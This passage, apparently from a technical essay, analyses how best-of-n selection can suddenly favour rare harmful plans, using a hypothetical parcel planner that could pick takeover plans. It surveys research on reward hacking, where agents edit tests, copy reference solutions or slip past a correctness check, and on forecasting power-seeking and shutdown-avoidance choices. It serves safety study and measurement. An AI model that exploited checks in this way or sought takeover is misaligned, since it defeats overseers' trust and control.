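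That reassurance doesn't extend to very rare classes. The model solved these problems about 27% of the time, and a correlation that is negligible at that rate can matter a great deal at 1 in 10,000. If an eighth of the parcel planner's batches have a base rate of 1 in 1,250 and the rest have a base rate of zero, the correlation is 0.0007 and the chance of executing a takeover plan can never exceed 12.5%. If the rates instead follow a smooth beta distribution with the same average and correlation, the chance approaches 100%, but it passes 50% only at about 180,000 candidates, compared with 6,931 for independent draws.

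These two cases follow a construction in *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), which shows that the average success rate and the correlation do not determine the curve's limit as n grows. Its example uses an average rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.1. If the rates follow a beta distribution, the chance of at least one success approaches 100%. If each rate is either zero or 19%, the chance levels off at 53%. A common shortcut replaces n with n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation, and predicts a limit of 65% in both cases. It is wrong because the formula describes how precisely n draws estimate an average, rather than the chance that at least one succeeds.

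### Tasks with a base rate of zero

Some tasks may make a takeover plan impossible. For example, a planner that can only reorder one driver's stops cannot rent every van in the city, however many routes it tries. Language models give almost any sequence of words a positive probability, but common sampling settings that discard the least likely words at each step can also make a plan impossible.

If a quarter of tasks have a base rate of exactly zero, the average chance of a takeover plan levels off at 75%, even though every other task switches completely. Bay and Yearick call such tasks a hard core and note that no amount of sampling will switch them. But a plateau in the average does not prove that they exist, because tasks with base rates of 1 in a billion would produce the same plateau at any ordinary n and then switch if n became large enough. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* notes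 more generally that a finite number of draws usually cannot distinguish a true ceiling from a very slow rise.

### Whether it is a phase transition

People often describe a sudden change in an AI system's behaviour as a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. Physicists reserve the term for a jump or kink in some property of a system. In standard models, this happens only in the limit of infinite size.

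The random energy model is a useful comparison because it also involves picking from a large set of independent random values. *Finite size corrections in the random energy model and the replica approach* (Derrida and Mottishaw, 2014) describes a system with 2^N states, each with an energy drawn from a normal distribution. At temperature T, the system occupies a state with probability proportional to exp(−energy/T). This weighting is the exponential tilt from penalised training, with low energy in place of a high score and T in place of β.

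As N goes to infinity, the model freezes at a critical temperature T_c. Above T_c, the system spreads over so many states that two copies have no chance of being in the same one. Below it, a few of the lowest-energy states hold most of the probability, and the chance that two copies coincide is on average 1 − T/T_c. This chance rises continuously from zero as the temperature falls below T_c, so its curve has a kink but no jump. For any finite N the kink is rounded off, and Derrida and Mottishaw calculate corrections below T_c that shrink roughly as 1/N.

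Freezing in this model concentrates probability on the best few states but involves no second class. *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (Levien and GrandPre, 2026) adds something closer to a takeover plan, a special item planted among many with normally distributed scores. The paper studies a learning problem in which the label of a set depends on its highest-scoring item. It uses a softmax, which weights items by the exponential of their scores, in place of the maximum. As the number of items n and the dimension d of the data go to infinity with (ln n)/d fixed, the weight on the planted item jumps from 0 to 1 when its score passes a threshold. If the softmax is sharp enough, that threshold is the highest score that the ordinary items typically reach.

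Each of these sets contains at most one planted item, so a larger n only adds competitors and makes the item less likely to win. In the mixture model of best-of-n, a larger n also adds more takeover plans.

Small systems can still behave somewhat like the infinite limit. In simulations with only 22 dimensions and three items per set, Levien and GrandPre found that training runs followed visibly different courses depending on which side of the boundary they started on. But the limiting equations become accurate slowly as the dimension grows, and they are least accurate near the transition.

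Best-of-n has a comparable limit. As shown earlier, if n = ε^(−a), the chance of a takeover plan jumps from 0 to 1 at a = 1 in the limit as ε goes to zero. Here ln(1/ε) plays the part of system size. The rise from 10% to 90% takes up 3.08/ln(1/ε) of the logarithmic scale, which is a third for the parcel planner. In the random energy model, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to about 13 two-valued components, since 2^13 is 8,192. A glass of water contains more than 10^24 molecules, so the rounding is too small to notice when it freezes. For the planner's transition to take up 1% of the scale, ε would have to be about 10^(−134).

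Water freezes because its molecules interact, whereas one sampled plan has no influence on the next. That difference alone doesn't rule out a phase transition, since the energies in the random energy model are also independent and the model still has one in the infinite limit. The planner's small effective size prevents a phase transition.

"Crossover", the physicists' word for a smooth change between two regimes, is therefore a more accurate term than "phase transition" for the switch in any planner a company could build. "Phase transition" would also wrongly suggest that a planner well below the critical n is safe.

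## What experiments show about sudden and smooth change

A direct test of the mixture model would measure the base rate ε of the rare class, vary n from well below 1/ε to well above it, and record which class each winner belongs to. Most relevant experiments did only part of this. Some found a sudden change in behaviour but did not vary n. Others varied n widely but reported only the average quality of the winners, which can change smoothly even if the winning class switches suddenly on individual tasks.

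### Experiments that record the winner's class

Yano and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they classify answers as correct or incorrect and study how the winner's class depends on n. They write the chance that a correct answer wins as a sum over k, the number of correct answers among the n samples. Each term is the probability of sampling k correct answers times the probability that one of them then gets the highest score.

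Yano and colleagues simplify the sum by replacing k with its typical value, np rounded down, where p is the chance that a single answer is correct. This works when batches contain many correct answers, but not for a rare class near its switch point. If p is 1 in 10,000, np rounds down to 0 for every n below 10,000. Under full separation, the simplified formula would jump from 0% at 9,999 candidates to 100% at 10,000, while the full sum gives 63% at both. Their conditions for the simplification exclude this case, but anyone who applied it to takeover plans would see a false threshold.

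*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tracks reward hacking, a rare and unwanted class of behavior. At each turn of a task, a selector model picks one of several actions the agent might take. The study counts an attempt as reward hacking if, for example, the agent edits the tests, copies the reference solution or fetches the answer from outside the environment. This happened in 0.9% of attempts without selection and 0.7% with it. Of the 17 flagged attempts, 13 exploited the environment or the program that checks the result.

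If the selector had always preferred the hacking action, choosing among four candidates would have raised the rate from 0.9% to about 3.5%, almost in proportion to the number of candidates. The rate stayed flat, which suggests that the selector did not favour hacks, as a switch would require. But 17 cases are too few to rule out a mild preference in either direction.

### Sudden shifts as networks grow

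In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed scores for tasks in four simulators, trained agents to maximise each one, and compared agents with neural networks of different sizes. For five of the nine scores, agents with larger networks earned less true reward, and for four of those five, their behaviour also changed suddenly as network size increased.

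| Simulator | Flaw in the score | Fall in true reward | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID response | Too little weight on health | No | No |
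| COVID response | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, cars on a slip road have to merge onto a busy highway. Simulated human drivers control most of the cars, and the agent controls the rest. The true goal includes a short average commute, but the score rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slightly slowed the traffic behind them. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. This left the passengers stuck but raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake.

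Merging and blocking look like the two classes of the mixture model, with blocking scoring higher. Larger networks might try blocking more often during training, which would correspond to a higher base rate, and training would then reinforce it. But Pan and colleagues varied network size, not n, so other explanations are possible. Small networks might have been unable to time the manoeuvre well enough to score higher with it, or their training might have settled on merging before they discovered blocking. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could train many agents of each size, count how many block the merge, and check how often each agent tried blocking early in training.

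The sharpness of the change is weak evidence about its cause. Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the simulator. If parameter count played the same role as n under full separation, the rise from 10% to 90% would span a third to two thirds of that range on a log scale. A much sharper change would suggest that something else was growing faster than the parameter count, or that a different mechanism caused the change.

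Pan and colleagues also assembled a set of agents for testing methods of detecting bad behaviour. One of the researchers labelled each agent acceptable, problematic or ambiguous according to its true reward, and the team left out the ambiguous ones. Of the remaining 74 agents, 38 were problematic. Leaving out the ambiguous agents is reasonable for testing a detector, but it makes the set a poor guide to how abrupt the change was, because a gradual transition would show up in the agents that were excluded.

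In the Atari game, when the score put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not caused such a fall. A test that varies only one kind of optimisation can therefore miss a failure that another kind would cause.

### Smooth averages over many prompts

Gao and colleagues found a smooth curve when they varied n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average true reward of the winners, measured relative to the base policy, closely follows

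R = d(α − βd).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model that does the scoring. True reward rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then falls, without a jump. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on up to 60,000. The formula also fit the new results, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data they already had.

The result makes some kinds of switch unlikely. Suppose every prompt had a class of very bad answers with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and these answers outscored all others. They would make up 9.5% of winners at 1,000 candidates and 99.8% at 60,000, and a formula based on the lower range would probably not have predicted the resulting drop. But a class confined to a few prompts could easily go unnoticed. If 2% of prompts switched, and the winners on those prompts became three standard deviations worse,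 the average across all prompts would fall by only 0.06 standard deviations. Differences in base rate between prompts would also spread this fall over a wide range of n.

Policy size also mattered less than in Pan and colleagues' simulators. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between score and true reward was nearly the same. This is consistent with the traffic result, because an average over a broad range of instructions can stay the same while behaviour changes on a few of them.

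Average true value can peak well before the switch point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls the n at which true reward peaks the hacking threshold, and gives a condition for finding it by setting the slope of the average to zero. Suppose that the score equals true value for ordinary parcel plans, and that a takeover plan is ten standard deviations worse than the average ordinary plan. Under full separation, average true value then peaks at about 250 candidates, when only 2.5% of winners are takeover plans, while the switch point is 6,931 candidates. The average starts to fall this early because each takeover does so much damage.

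Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the benefit of selection depends on the amount of data used to train the scorer. They derived a rule for the largest achievable gain in true reward. It grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the allowed KL divergence. When K exceeds ln M, further optimisation cannot add much, because the scorer doesn't know enough to identify better answers.

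The experiment used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judgement. The team sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these comparisons and tested them on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the data support very slow growth more firmly than they support the √(ln M) formula.

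This smooth curve shows change with the amount of training data, not with n. For each scorer, Aouad and colleagues found the n with the highest average true reward and plotted that peak. This leaves out larger n, where a harmful class would take over. Their theory also assumes that the true rewards of all answers come from a single normal distribution, so it includes no separate class that could produce a switch.

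The sample sizes limit which classes the experiment could have revealed. A batch of 600 answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one member of a class with a base rate of 1 in 600, and a 5.8% chance for a class with a base rate of 1 in 10,000. If every training prompt had a 1-in-10,000 class, the full set of 600,000 answers would contain about 60 examples, and the scorer could perhaps learn something from them. If only one prompt had such a class, the training data would most likely contain no examples.

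The test prompts allow a deeper search, because each has 8,192 answers.

| Base rate on every test prompt | Chance that 8,192 answers include the class | Expected number of prompts, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.97% | 128 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 56% | 72 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.9% | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.8% | 1 |

Even a class that appears in most of these sets would be hard to spot in the overall distribution of true reward. At 1 in 1,000, it would contribute about eight of the 8,192 answers to a prompt, too few to form a visible bump in a histogram. Aouad and colleagues report average true reward but not which kind of answer won, so we cannot tell from their results whether such a class started winning on a few prompts.

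### Decline past a critical number of candidates

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n can do worse as n grows beyond a critical value. They measure regret, the difference in true reward between a good comparison policy and best-of-n. Their upper limit on regret has one term that shrinks roughly as 1/n, because larger batches are more likely to contain a good answer, and another that grows as

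√(n × e²),

where e is the scorer's root-mean-square error on draws from the base policy.

The growing term arises because, as derived earlier, best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely. The average squared error among winners is therefore at most n × e², and the average error is at most √n × e. Balancing the two terms gives a best n that grows roughly as e^(−2/3), so reducing the scorer's error to a tenth raises the best n by a factor of only about 4.6.

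Huang and colleagues show that the growing term can be real by constructing tasks on which best-of-n does badly. The simplest task has one good answer, one neutral answer and one bad answer. The bad answer has a base rate of 1/(2n) but gets the highest score. Under this full separation, best-of-n returns the bad answer at least 39% of the time.

A scorer can make this mistake and still look accurate, because a rare answer contributes to the average error only in proportion to its base rate. With 10,000 candidates, the bad answer has a base rate of 1 in 20,000, so scoring it 1 when its true value is 0 would add only 0.00005 to the average squared error. In the parcel example, a prediction program with a root-mean-square error of one percentage point could be wrong by up to 100 percentage points on a class with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, if it made no other errors.

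A more elaborate construction has an endless list of answers, each a quarter as likely as the one before. For any given n, Huang and colleagues pick an answer from the list whose probability is at least 3/n, give it the highest score, and make its true value lower than its competitors'. A single draw misses this answer with probability at most 1 − 3/n, so all n draws miss it with probability at most

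(1 − 3/n)^n < e^(−3) ≈ 5%,

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Best-of-n therefore returns the bad answer more than 95% of the time. This is the full-separation formula with nε equal to at least 3.

The proof uses a different bad answer for each n, so it does not describe what happens on one task as n grows. It shows that for every sufficiently large n there is some task on which selection goes wrong. If the bad answer's base rate stayed at 1 in 20,000, best-of-n would return it 4.9% of the time at 1,000 candidates, 39% at 10,000 and 99.3% at 100,000. After that, more candidates could do little further harm. The theorem's lower bound on regret, however, keeps growing with n, up to a maximum, because the task changes too.

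Huang and colleagues also tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They sampled about 20,000 answers to each problem from several small language models and scored the answers with four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy at 8,192 candidates, relative to a single random answer.

| Language model | OASST scorer | Gemma scorer | Llama scorer | ArmoRM scorer |
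|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +1.2 | +5.7 | +5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +11.5 | +27.4 | +30.5 |

With the OASST scorer, accuracy first improved and then fell below that of a random answer. With the other three scorers, accuracy was still higher with 8,192 candidates than without selection. The critical n therefore depends heavily on the scorer, and for a good scorer it may be larger than any number of candidates a developer would use.

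Accuracy shows which class the winner belongs to, right or wrong, but wrong answers to these problems were not rare in general. The decline might have come from a rare kind of wrong answer that the OASST scorer greatly overrated, or from many ordinary mistakes that it slightly favored. To find out, researchers would have to sort the winning mistakes by type and measure how often the base policy produces each type.

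For one problem, Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of correct and incorrect answers separately. The ArmoRM scorer rated at least one correct answer above every incorrect one. With this partial separation, best-of-n would choose a correct answer once n was large enough.

At large n, the estimated curve for a single problem also depends on only a handful of answers. Huang and colleagues drew 50 batches of up to 8,192 answers from the same set of about 20,000. In roughly nine out of ten batches of the largest size, the winner would be one of the five highest-scoring answers in the set. The average over about 1,000 problems can still be accurate.

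### Searches that found a loophole

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write faster programs for graphics chips. Some of the reported speed-ups were false. After outside users tested the programs, Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. A program that skips its work can run very fast, so a search for speed will favour it if the check fails.

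This illustrates how selection can find a rare exploit, but it doesn't test the curve. To test it, we would need to know how many programs the system tried for each task and what share of them cheated. If a search through 1,000 programs returns a cheat, the base rate could be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, because a cheat would be likely to turn up either way. Evolutionary search also builds new programs from earlier successful ones, so the base rate can rise during the search, as it does in repeated rounds of selection.

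Wahi describes a sudden change caused by one edit to a prompt. The share of explanations that an AI judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. An edit to a shared prompt affects every later answer, so it can change the base policy in one step even if n stays the same.

### A direct test

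Researchers could test the switch with a class that a program can recognise, such as solutions to coding tasks that tamper with the tests. They could set the base rate exactly by taking 99% of samples from an ordinary model and 1% from a model told to cheat. They would then score and classify every sample.

One large pool of samples is enough to estimate the whole curve. Rank the S samples in the pool from lowest to highest score, and suppose that a cheating sample has rank r. It wins a batch of n if the batch contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the r − 1 samples below it. The share of all possible batches that it wins is therefore

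C(r − 1, n − 1) / C(S, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding this up over all cheating samples gives the estimated chance that a cheat wins. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues already use the same kind of average for rewards, so they would only need to replace each reward with 1 for a cheat and 0 for anything else.

If batches of n are drawn from a fixed pool of S samples, S must be much larger than n. The highest-scoring sample is selected in a share n/S of all batches, so at n = S/2 the same sample is selected in half of them. If 1 plan in 100 is a cheat and every cheat outscores every other plan, the chance of selecting a cheat should pass 10% at about 10 candidates, 50% at 69, 90% at 229 and 99% at 458. Testing a hundred separate batches of 458 would take about 46,000 samples. The same test at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 4.6 million.

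A test would be circular if researchers measured the base rate and score distributions in one pool and then compared the general formula with best-of-n results from the same pool, because the two would agree almost automatically. A better test would make the prediction first, as Gao and colleagues did. Researchers could measure 10,000 samples, predict the curve up to 500 candidates, and check it on 50,000 new samples. Under full separation, the results should form a straight line with a slope of 1 on the complementary log-log plot described earlier. For the parcel planner, a gap of three standard deviations between the classes would lower the average slope between 10% and 90% to about 0.57.

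It would also help to record how many cheats each batch contains. This separates batches with no cheats from those in which a cheat lost to an honest solution, the division Yano and colleagues use in their theory. The results could be reported as in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training against automatic checkers, which counts correct answers and successful hacks separately, then gives hacks as a share of all accepted answers. A rise in that share would indicate growing reliance on hacks, even while the acceptance rate improves. However, the study's checks during training used eight prompts with four answers each, and 32 answers would usually miss a class much rarer than 1 in 32.

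When researchers plant the rare class of plans, they choose the mixture themselves, so each sample is independent and the base rate stays fixed. The experiment therefore tests only how the scorer treats the two classes. Repeating it with cheating that a model produces without being instructed to would also test whether samples are independent and the base rate is fixed.

Results for a fairly common class may not carry over to a rarer one. At a base rate of 1 in 100, a score gap of three standard deviations puts the switch point at almost the same n as full separation would. At 1 in 10,000, the same gap makes the switch point about ten times larger than it would be with full separation. Researchers should therefore repeat the test at several planted base rates ε, such as 1 in 30, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and check whether the switch point grows in proportion to 1/ε or faster.

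## Estimating how rare the class is before selection reaches it

Under full separation, the base rate of the rare class alone determines the switch point. Researchers who plant the class in an experiment know this rate, but a company that wants to sample more plans per decision usually doesn't. The simplest way to estimate the rate is to draw plans from the planner, without selecting among them, and count how many are takeover plans.

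### Counting plans

If the company draws N plans and finds no takeover plans, the base rate ε may still be above zero. A planner with base rate ε produces such a clean sample with probability (1 − ε)^N, which falls to 5% when ε is about 3/N, because ln 20 is about 3.0. Statisticians therefore use 3/N as a 95% upper limit on the base rate, so a clean sample of 10,000 plans gives a limit of about 1 in 3,300. The parcel planner, whose base rate is 1 in 10,000, would produce a clean sample of that size 37% of the time. The limit rises to 4.7/N if the sample contains one takeover plan and to 6.3/N if it contains two.

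The chance of executing a takeover plan is at most nε, so a sample of N plans with no takeover plans in it gives an upper bound of about 3n/N. To get that bound down to 1%, the company needs such a sample of at least 300n plans.

| Candidates per decision (n) | Clean sample needed for a 1% limit per decision | Clean sample needed for a 1% limit over 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 3 million |
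| 100 | 30,000 | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 300 million |
| 10,000 | 3 million | 3 billion |

Drawing 300n plans takes as much sampling as running best-of-n 300 times. If none of those 300 runs selects a takeover plan, the company gets the same 1% limit, and its staff have to read only the 300 winners. But that limit applies only to the scorer and the value of n used in the test, whereas a limit on the base rate holds for any scorer.

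A planner is unlikely to pass such a test unless its base rate is far below the limit. For a 95% chance of a clean sample, the base rate must be about 0.05/N, a sixtieth of the limit. With 100 candidates per decision, that is about 1 in 585,000.

Counting also depends on recognising takeover plans. If reviewers miss a fifth of them, the upper limit rises from 3/N to 3.75/N. If a program reviews the plans and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 ordinary plans, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real takeover plan.

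Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a small sample can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples. The number of samples also changed which models looked safest.

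OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave by simulating deployment with realistic prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this method also becomes imprecise when a behaviour is rare enough, because the expected number of examples is the sample size times the behaviour's probability.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

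Some prompts produce a rare behaviour far more often than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast what will happen with many more prompts. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer shows the behaviour. For the parcel planner, p is the base rate ε on one task.

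To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues first convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then take the ten highest-scoring prompts and plot the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score. Under extreme value theory, these points should lie roughly on a straight line if the scores have a Gumbel-type tail. Finally, they extend the line to find the score that only 1 prompt in 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, would exceed.

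On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the riskiest prompt by the same factor. Suppose the parcel company finds that the riskiest 1 in 100 of its tasks have a base rate of at least 1 in 10 million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have a base rate of at least 1 in 100,000. The value of −ln ε falls from 16.1 to 11.5, a factor of 5/7. Multiplying by 5/7 again gives 8.2, so the forecast base rate is about 1 in 3,700 for the riskiest of 10,000 tasks and, after one more step, about 1 in 360 for the riskiest of 100,000. Under full separation, the switch point would fall from about 69,000 candidates for the riskiest of 1,000 tasks to about 2,600 for the riskiest of 10,000.

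In one experiment, Jones and colleagues studied behaviour related to high-leverage plans. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions under them. Of the 107 questions, 41 tested for power-seeking, and the rest tested for avoiding shutdown or moving the model's own weights or other important information elsewhere. In one power-seeking question, a government agency offers the assistant a choice between analysing data for existing policies and creating new ones. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned answer.

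The team used 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal fit, which uses a bell curve for the scores of all the test prompts. A second experiment, on requests for dangerous information, used the same range of sizes. The table gives errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

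| Forecast | Measure | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | Average log error | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | Share of forecasts that were too low | 24% | About 92% |
| Share of system prompts that make the misaligned choice the likelier one | Average log error | 1.05 | 4.10 |
| Highest probability of giving dangerous information | Average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
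| Highest probability of giving dangerous information | Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

A company that overestimates the base rate will sample fewer candidates than it safely could, and one that underestimates it may choose an n past the switch point without knowing. The line through the top ten usually gave an estimate that was too high, and the log-normal fit usually gave one that was too low.

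The small errors in the first row overstate how well the method works when a company needs it most. When no test prompt made the misaligned answer the likelier one, the method's average log error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. When the team combined answers across random sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. These results also average over all three types of question, so they don't show how accurate the forecasts were for power-seeking alone.

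Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, which would not hold for a parcel company that expanded from small towns to capital cities. Their forecasts also depend on only ten values, so a different test set can give a noticeably different line.

Another advantage of multiple-choice answers is that one calculation gives p exactly, because a model assigns a probability to each answer letter. A takeover plan can take countless forms, so adding up their probabilities is impossible. For whole answers about dangerous substances, the team instead drew at least 100 samples for each of 10,000 prompts, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate. But 100 samples would almost always miss a class with a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

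### Estimating probabilities too small to count

If a probability is far below 1/N, a direct count from N samples is nearly always zero, whether the true value is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 10^20. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied other ways to estimate such probabilities, a problem they call low probability estimation. Their task was to estimate how likely a small language model is, given random input text, to have one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its top prediction for the next token, which is simple enough to check by brute force.

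They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. For each combination of model and input type, they ran the model on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) and picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method was limited to 2^16 model calls (65,536).

Wu and Hilton tested two approaches, importance sampling and activation extrapolation. Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target token more likely, then weights each input to correct for the change. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would combine to produce the token. Suppose an output requires two conditions, each of which holds for 1 input in 10,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs contains about seven examples of each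 condition but almost certainly none of both together. If the conditions are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of both, which is 1 in 100 million. Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Both approaches beat direct sampling, and importance sampling did better overall. However, importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the output, while extrapolation can give a positive estimate without a single example. Extrapolation could therefore estimate how often a planner produces takeover plans before anyone has seen one.

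Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models, inputs and range of probabilities. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens, because activations can be uncorrelated without being independent. The approaches rank differently in the two papers, probably in part because Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A company estimating an unknown base rate could not make that adjustment.

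Parulekar and Liu also tested a new version of multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into several more common steps. A parcel company could use the basic idea by ranking plans by the share of the city's vans they rent. It would draw 1,000 plans, keep the top tenth, and generate variations that rent at least as many vans, in proportion to how often the planner would write them. It would repeat the last two steps until it reached takeover plans. If that took four steps with a one-in-ten chance each, the estimated base rate would be 1 in 10,000. Under ideal conditions, 4,000 plans would give an estimate with a standard error of about 19%. A direct count would need about 280,000 plans for the same precision.

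Splitting works only if intermediate plans lead towards the rare class. The two-class mixture has no such plans, so it is a hard case. A search that ranked plans by how many vans they rent might also never find the plans that take control of the traffic lights.

In Parulekar and Liu's tests, splitting had less bias than extrapolation, but its errors varied more from token to token. Splitting did at least as well as extrapolation when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation did better because it usually overestimated. A company deciding how far to raise n might therefore prefer extrapolation, even though it is less accurate overall.

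### From single tokens to whole plans

These experiments are far from measuring the rate of takeover plans. The event is a single token, while a plan may contain thousands, and no single token makes it a takeover plan. The inputs are strings of independently chosen tokens, not realistic requests. The largest model has four layers, and Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their results hold at modern scale. The experiments also vary the input and always take the model's top prediction, whereas best-of-n draws many different plans for the same request.

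*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies complete stories rather than single tokens. It estimates how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories, would write something very hard to read. The method repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result so that hard-to-read stories become more common. The resulting distribution is an exponential tilt, as in penalised training, with a readability measure in place of the score. Reweighting the stories removes the tilt and gives their probability under the original model.

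Angell and colleagues come closest to estimating ε, by applying importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. They alter a model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose an altered parcel planner writes takeover plans 10% of the time, and each such plan is 1,000 times as likely as under the original planner. A sample of 500 contains about 50 takeover plans. Weighting each by 1/1,000 and dividing the total by 500 gives the correct base rate, 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 from the original planner would contain no takeover plans 95% of the time.

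The method can miss a kind of plan that the altered planner rarely writes. If the alteration encouraged van rentals but not control of traffic lights, the estimate would probably leave out most plans that control traffic lights. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the altered model with the original, or switching back to the original partway through an answer.

Some of their tests measured sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) and hallucination (making things up). For each trait, two open models answered 20 leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for the rarest behaviour. Across the study, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The team checked the estimates against 10,000 direct samples, which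 are themselves imprecise for rare behaviour. If 10 of the 10,000 samples show a behaviour, its true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

The researchers had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training, and some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate of ε for "reduce late deliveries" may therefore be badly wrong for "make sure parcels arrive on time". The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it on single answers from models that don't reason step by step before answering. A planning agent would usually reason first and act over many steps.

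Eshra and colleagues need no access to the weights. They generate prompts from random numbers and use splitting to move towards prompts that produce extreme answers. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write excessively long answers. But they caution that these estimates don't measure how often this happens in real use, because the probability depends on their artificial distribution of prompts. Their method also takes only one fixed answer per prompt, so it would need to change to estimate how often a planner writes takeover plans for one task.

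### What flood records show about extrapolation

Hydrologists have long had to estimate the likelihood of floods that may not appear in their records. A year's highest flood is the largest of a batch, like the plan that best-of-n selects. If ordinary and extreme floods have different causes, a curve fitted to a short record may describe only the ordinary ones.

In 1984, Rossi and colleagues proposed a two-component extreme value distribution for such cases. Pinheiro and Ferrari (2015), in *A comparative review of generalizations of the Gumbel extreme value distribution*, describe one component as frequent, milder floods and the other as rarer floods that vary more and tend to be more severe. In one common form, the probability that no flood in a year exceeds height x is

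exp(−Λ₁e^(−x/θ₁) − Λ₂e^(−x/θ₂)).

Here Λ₁ and Λ₂ are the average numbers of floods of each kind per year, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their average heights.

Suppose a river has ten ordinary floods a year, averaging 1 metre, and one storm flood every 20 years, averaging 4 metres. A 30-year record has a 22% chance of containing no storm floods. Even if it contains one, that flood has about a 50% chance of being lower than the highest ordinary flood of a typical year, so it may not stand out.

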